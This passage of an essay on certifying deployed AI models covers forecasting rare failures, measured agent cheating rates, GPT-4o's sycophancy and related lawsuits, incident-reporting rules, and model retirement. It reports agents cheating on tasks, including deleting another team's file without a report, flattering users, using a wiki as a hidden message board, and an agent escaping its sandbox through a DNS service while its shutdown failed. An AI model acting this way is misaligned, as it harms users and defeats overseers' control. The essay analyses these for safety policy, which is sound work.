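| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk over 90,000, the prediction was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 percent of the time. Across all the sizes they tried in their main misuse experiment, that figure was 72 percent, and the forecast was below the true risk 34 percent of the time. They also forecast whether a model would choose to seek power or avoid shutdown in multiple-choice questions, again with fairly small errors.

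This is much better than waiting for a failure, and a developer could keep updating the forecast with real queries after deployment. But Jones and colleagues never forecast to more than a thousand times the number of test queries. With a million test queries, a forecast of that range would cover a billion queries, which is less than a day of traffic for a popular service. They also assume that future queries come from the same source as the test queries, and they don't consider attackers who adapt to the model.

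Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the method can fail on real prompts. They took user prompts to chatbots that the dataset marked as toxic, and forecast how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, in one example by a factor of about 60. The underlying problem is that a test may lack a rare kind of query that later turns up in use. If the model's behaviour on common queries reveals little about its behaviour on the rare kind, no forecasting method can make up for the missing queries.

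They propose training the model until the forecast is accurate. In an experiment where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the forecast's squared error about sixtyfold and also lowered the worst-case risk. If a developer did this before freezing a model, the model's record would be better evidence. However, the model can learn to fail predictably only on the kinds of input someone thought to include in the training, or on sufficiently similar ones.

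Measuring very small probabilities directly takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number needed with a method called importance sampling. The researchers alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the copy and correct for the difference. If the copy is 10,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. Testers therefore need fewer samples to study a query they already have, but the method doesn't find the queries they are missing.

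### How often AI agents cheat now

All of this concerns failures too rare to appear in a test. Some kinds of misbehaviour are still common enough to measure directly. Gray Swan gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counts how often they cheat. In one, according to Faisal, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. These are the results from December 2026:

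| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences between the best models are uncertain, since the 95 percent interval for Opus 5.5's cheating rate is 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Even if a model never cheated in 125 runs, that would show only that its rate was below 2.4 percent. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers.

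Cheating rates also depend heavily on the task. Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34 percent of runs on the task that peralice designed to tempt it, eight times its average here. The UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, with 475 runs per model, produced higher rates than Gray Swan's best. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7.

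GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8 percent cheating rate is eight million times aviation's target of one in a billion. The two numbers measure different things, because hardly any cheating is catastrophic and the scenarios give agents an opportunity to cheat that most real tasks don't. If only one cheat in ten million did catastrophic harm, there would be 0.8 catastrophes per billion tasks, slightly better than the aviation target. But an agent service that handled a billion such tasks a day would still cause a catastrophe on most days.

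A regulator might accept a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe per year. At a billion tasks a day, that would require a rate below about 3 catastrophes per million billion tasks. Showing this from a clean record alone would take about 3,000 years of operation without a catastrophe. The number of tasks per day doesn't change the time required, because a busier service builds up its record faster but also needs a proportionally lower rate per task.

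## Harms from GPT-4o that surfaced after release

ChatGPT began using GPT-4o in May 2024. The harms people now most often blame on the model, delusions and suicides, became public a year or more later. OpenAI had changed the model several times by then, so it is hard to tell which version to blame.

### What OpenAI tested

OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card in August 2024, three months after releasing the model. Staff and more than 100 outside testers had checked whether the model could help with hacking or biological weapons, persuade people, or act on its own, and OpenAI rated the overall risk as medium. OpenAI also noted that some early testers had talked to the model as if they shared a bond with it. Their remarks seemed harmless, but OpenAI wanted to study what happened over longer periods.

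The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI rushed this work. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the state says that the company spent one week on the evaluation and that Sam Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time.

More time might not have helped, because OpenAI was mostly looking for other problems. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the tests that could block a launch mainly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also checked how models answered questions about suicide and health, but its release process had no test for sycophancy, which means flattering users and agreeing with them even when they are wrong. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance and for replies to people with delusions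 as new in October 2025, 17 months after GPT-4o came out.

### The April 2025 update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o much more sycophantic. The model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger pangs. ChatGPT replied with slogans celebrating hunger.

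OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an invented example, an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80 percent of the weight, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.72 to 0.58. At 50 percent, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60. OpenAI believes that several changes, each of which had looked good separately, combined to weaken the main signal in a similar way.

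The new version did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it before launch liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that the model was misbehaving, and on Monday it began restoring the old version.

Two days is fast, and it was possible because anyone could see the flattery in a single reply.

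### Harm that builds up over weeks

Other harms take many conversations to develop. OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* that safeguards can weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when somebody first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards.

Suppose the chance of a harmful reply is one in a million on the first message, two in a million on the second, and so on. If the replies fail independently, the chance of at least one failure in *n* messages is approximately

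1 − *e*^(−*n*(*n* + 1)/2,000,000)

In an invented example, a tester who tries 1,000 separate one-message conversations has a 0.1 percent chance of seeing a failure, while a user who sends 1,000 messages in one conversation has a 39 percent chance. With 2,000 messages, the user's chance rises to 86 percent. The example shows how a model can pass many short tests and still be dangerous to its heaviest users.

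Longer tests would help only partly, because the user changes too. A tester who plays a person in crisis for an afternoon doesn't lose sleep, stop seeing friends or come to depend on the replies. OpenAI also says the signs of danger can be spread across messages or buried in ordinary conversation, so a reviewer might find nothing wrong with any single reply. Users' ratings can also miss these changes. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes a statement in which OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

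In October 2025, OpenAI estimated what percentage of ChatGPT users show signs of crisis in a given week. *OpenAI enhances ChatGPT's responses to mental health concerns* gives the percentages, and TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) puts ChatGPT's total weekly users at more than 800 million.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million |
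|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI warns that such conversations are rare and hard to measure. The estimates also don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, since many would have been in crisis anyway and some may have got help from it. If a model raised the rate of suicidal planning by a twentieth, from 0.15 to 0.1575 percent, that would be 60,000 more people every week, but a trial would need about 4.3 million people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. OpenAI has enough users for a trial of that size, but a small test of a new version, like the one before the April update, would be far too small to detect the effect.

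OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve its models' replies. By OpenAI's own measurements, reported in Windows Report's *OpenAI Reveals Data on ChatGPT Users Showing Signs of Mental Health Crises*, the new GPT-5 gave 52 percent fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about self-harm. A certificate that kept GPT-4o frozen would also have kept its higher rate of undesirable replies.

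### What the lawsuits allege

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI over his conversations with GPT-4o. Other lawsuits followed. Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) alleges that Jacob Irwin spent 63 days in psychiatric hospitals and that ChatGPT encouraged his belief that he had a theory allowing faster-than-light travel. Carroll's *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (2026) describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who says the chatbot fed his mania. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers another suit, in which a mother blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death.

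State governments acted more slowly. In December 2025, a group of attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs" (letter published by the Iowa Attorney General). Several states subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 (Fortune, 2026), and Florida sued the same month. Eight more states sued on October 14. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception, saying it presented ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. The states want changes to ChatGPT as well as penalties and damages. Some also want to restrict self-improving AI unless developers can show that it is aligned with human values, according to *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (Xinhua, 2026).

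These are one side's claims. OpenAI has admitted that the April update was sycophantic and that safeguards can weaken in long conversations, but neither admission establishes that GPT-4o caused a particular death. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes the company's reply to the states, which says that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) adds that all the allegations may predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states doubt that the new version is any safer.

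The time from GPT-4o's release to the first clear public sign of each problem was roughly:

| Problem | First clear public sign | Time since release |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme flattery | Users' complaints, April 2025 | 11 months |
| Delusions | Press reports, May 2025 | 12 months |
| Suicide | The Raine lawsuit, August 2025 | 15 months |
| Attachment that makes withdrawal difficult | Protests when OpenAI removed the model, August 2025 | 15 months |

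A regulator reviewing the public record six months after release would have found little beyond the testers' remarks about a bond. The delay includes the time for harm to develop, for a family to find the conversations, and for somebody to publish them. Cheaper or faster testing before release wouldn't shorten any of these.

### Several models under one name

By May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT, each involving new post-training. Including the original, ChatGPT used six versions in a year, or about two months each, so no single frozen model accounts for the full year's record.

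During the April update, between Thursday and the following Tuesday, a user could have talked to the old version, the new one, the new one with different standing instructions from OpenAI, and then the old one again. ChatGPT labeled all of them GPT-4o. OpenAI didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and its release notes gave too little detail.

Combining data from all versions can hide a harmful one. If an update triples the rate of some harm but lasts only three days, the average rate over the year rises by 2 × 3/365, or 1.6 percent, which is too small to notice in the yearly total.

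From September 2025, the model name shown to a ChatGPT user could be wrong. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI was starting to send some sensitive conversations to reasoning models such as GPT-5-thinking, so a distressed person who had chosen GPT-4o might get the most important replies from another model.

To attribute an incident to the right version, a certifier would need the developer to keep:

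- a digital fingerprint of the weights that produced each reply
- the standing instructions, stored memories and safety filters in use at the time
- any switch to another model during the conversation
- the number of people who used each version, for how long, and how many messages they sent
- a working copy of every version, so that investigators can replay the conversation

The usage numbers matter because ten incidents among a million users is a much lower rate than ten among a thousand. Storing these records would also create a huge archive of private conversations, so the certifier would need strict rules on who can read them. OpenAI already offers programmers dated versions of GPT-4o that don't change, and one of those could in principle accumulate its own record.

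Old conversations can also help test new models. Researchers at OpenAI had models continue conversations from WildChat, a public collection two to three years old, and predicted the models' failure rates in real use surprisingly well. The predictions were least accurate where people's use had changed most, especially in technical and agentic work. A certifier who relied on this method would have to keep collecting new conversations, even for a frozen model.

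### Who has to report an incident

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws mostly on news stories. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar database that collects news reports automatically. Neither can include a harm that no journalist, plaintiff or researcher has described.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They have to report "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

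- theft of or tampering with the weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property in a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

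A suicide after months of conversation probably fits none of these. The reports are also confidential, though the state will publish anonymous yearly summaries starting in 2027.

The EU's AI Act would cover such a death, because it requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including ones where a model indirectly led to someone's death or serious harm to their health. The European Commission's voluntary code of practice sets the reporting deadlines, which start when the provider learns that its model was involved. But models that were on the market before August 2025, including GPT-4o, have until August 2027 to comply, which is 18 months after GPT-4o left ChatGPT.

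OpenAI added its own scheme in September 2026 with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a case, and safety staff decide how to handle it. Fried and Sabin (2026) report the scheme's deadlines in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* and quote OpenAI's Kai Chen as saying that the industry has no common disclosure standards.

| Scheme | What to report | To whom | How fast |
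|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anything, voluntarily | Editors, who publish it | No deadline |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| SB 53, if death or serious injury is imminent | The same | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days |
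| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breaches | The same | 5 days |
| EU code | Deaths | The same | 10 days |
| EU code | Other serious harm, including to mental health | The same | 15 days |
| OpenAI's framework | Misbehaviour by its models | The public | 6 or 12 business days, longer for complex cases |

All the compulsory deadlines depend on the company knowing about an incident and classifying it as one. OpenAI's agents once used an abandoned German wiki as a message board and left about 17,000 posts. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers reconstructed the deleted pages and that OpenAI had treated the episode as a research matter rather than a security one. Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that the company had known for weeks. The earliest of the six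 incidents OpenAI disclosed along with its framework dated from the previous October, so the public learned of it about 11 months after it happened.

Harm to users is even easier to miss. A coroner may never see the dead person's chats, and someone who loses a job or a marriage over a delusion has nobody to report it to.

### The escape in September 2026

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent working on a search task without internet access escaped its sandbox, a sealed environment for training and testing. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the agent found a service that translates website names into numerical addresses and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. Monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training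 After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It had also paused training for two weeks in July, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and had announced tighter security on August 18. The new controls lasted 33 days before this escape. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to October 1, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the escape to a configuration error. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI expects to have to pause again.

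The company was still training this model, so the escape isn't part of any frozen model's record. It does test the kind of controls that a certificate for a frozen agent might depend on. As far as OpenAI has disclosed, the agent did no serious damage, which makes this a near miss. (Transluce found signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange that weekend, and OpenAI hadn't responded when Kahn wrote.)

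Near misses are useful because disasters are too rare to count. Suppose a company has 20 escapes a year, its monitor misses 10 percent of them, and its automatic shutdown fails in 25 percent of those the monitor catches. Then 32.5 percent of escapes (1 − 0.9 × 0.75), or 6.5 a year, are not stopped promptly. If one in 50 of those does severe harm, the company should expect a disaster about every eight years. By the rule of three, one year without a disaster would show only that the rate is below about three a year.

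The one-in-50 figure is still a guess, because near misses show how often the safeguards fail but provide little evidence about how bad the result would be. They also provide no evidence about a kind of disaster that has never come close to happening.

Each near miss can also become a new test. IT Brief New Zealand describes an earlier OpenAI model that kept looking for ways past its restrictions during a limited internal rollout. OpenAI halted access, wrote new evaluations based on the failures and rebuilt parts of its monitoring. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the September escape, says investigations of such incidents should be part of the safety case for a training run.

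However, if a company could lose its certificate by reporting too many near misses, it would have a reason to report fewer. A regulator would do better to penalise the company for hiding a near miss or failing to fix its cause, and to stage a few harmless escapes to check that staff report them.

### Taking a model away

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested, and OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that it restored the model only for paying customers. Some of them relied on it for creative work, and others preferred its warmth.

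OpenAI's second attempt to retire GPT-4o, on February 13, 2026, succeeded. OpenAI (2026) explained the decision by saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that it had given newer models more of the personality people missed. If the percentage is of 800 million users, it amounts to 800,000 people. The announcement did not mention the lawsuits.

Even then, programmers could still use the model through OpenAI's programming interface (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people building their own replacements. OpenAI also gives organisations extra time when their work depends on an older model (OpenAI, *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*).

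OpenAI controlled the weights, had a newer model ready and faced no legal obstacle, yet it needed two attempts and six months to retire GPT-4o. A model with an indefinite certificate could be in use for ten years, and by then hospitals, schools and government offices might have built their work around it. Under a cap, the developer might not be allowed to offer them a better one. A regulator might still act quickly after a disaster, as aviation authorities did with the 737 MAX. But it would have a much harder time acting on a statistical finding that the model slightly raised the suicide rate, especially if millions of people said the model had helped them.

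Withdrawing a model suddenly could also hurt people. OpenAI estimated that more than a million users a week showed heightened attachment to ChatGPT, and some of them might be in crisis on the day their model is withdrawn. So a certifier should ask for a withdrawal plan before approving a model. The developer could stop accepting new users first, warn existing ones and offer them help, and require business customers to keep a working alternative. It could also switch the model off for one announced day each year to find out who can't manage without it.
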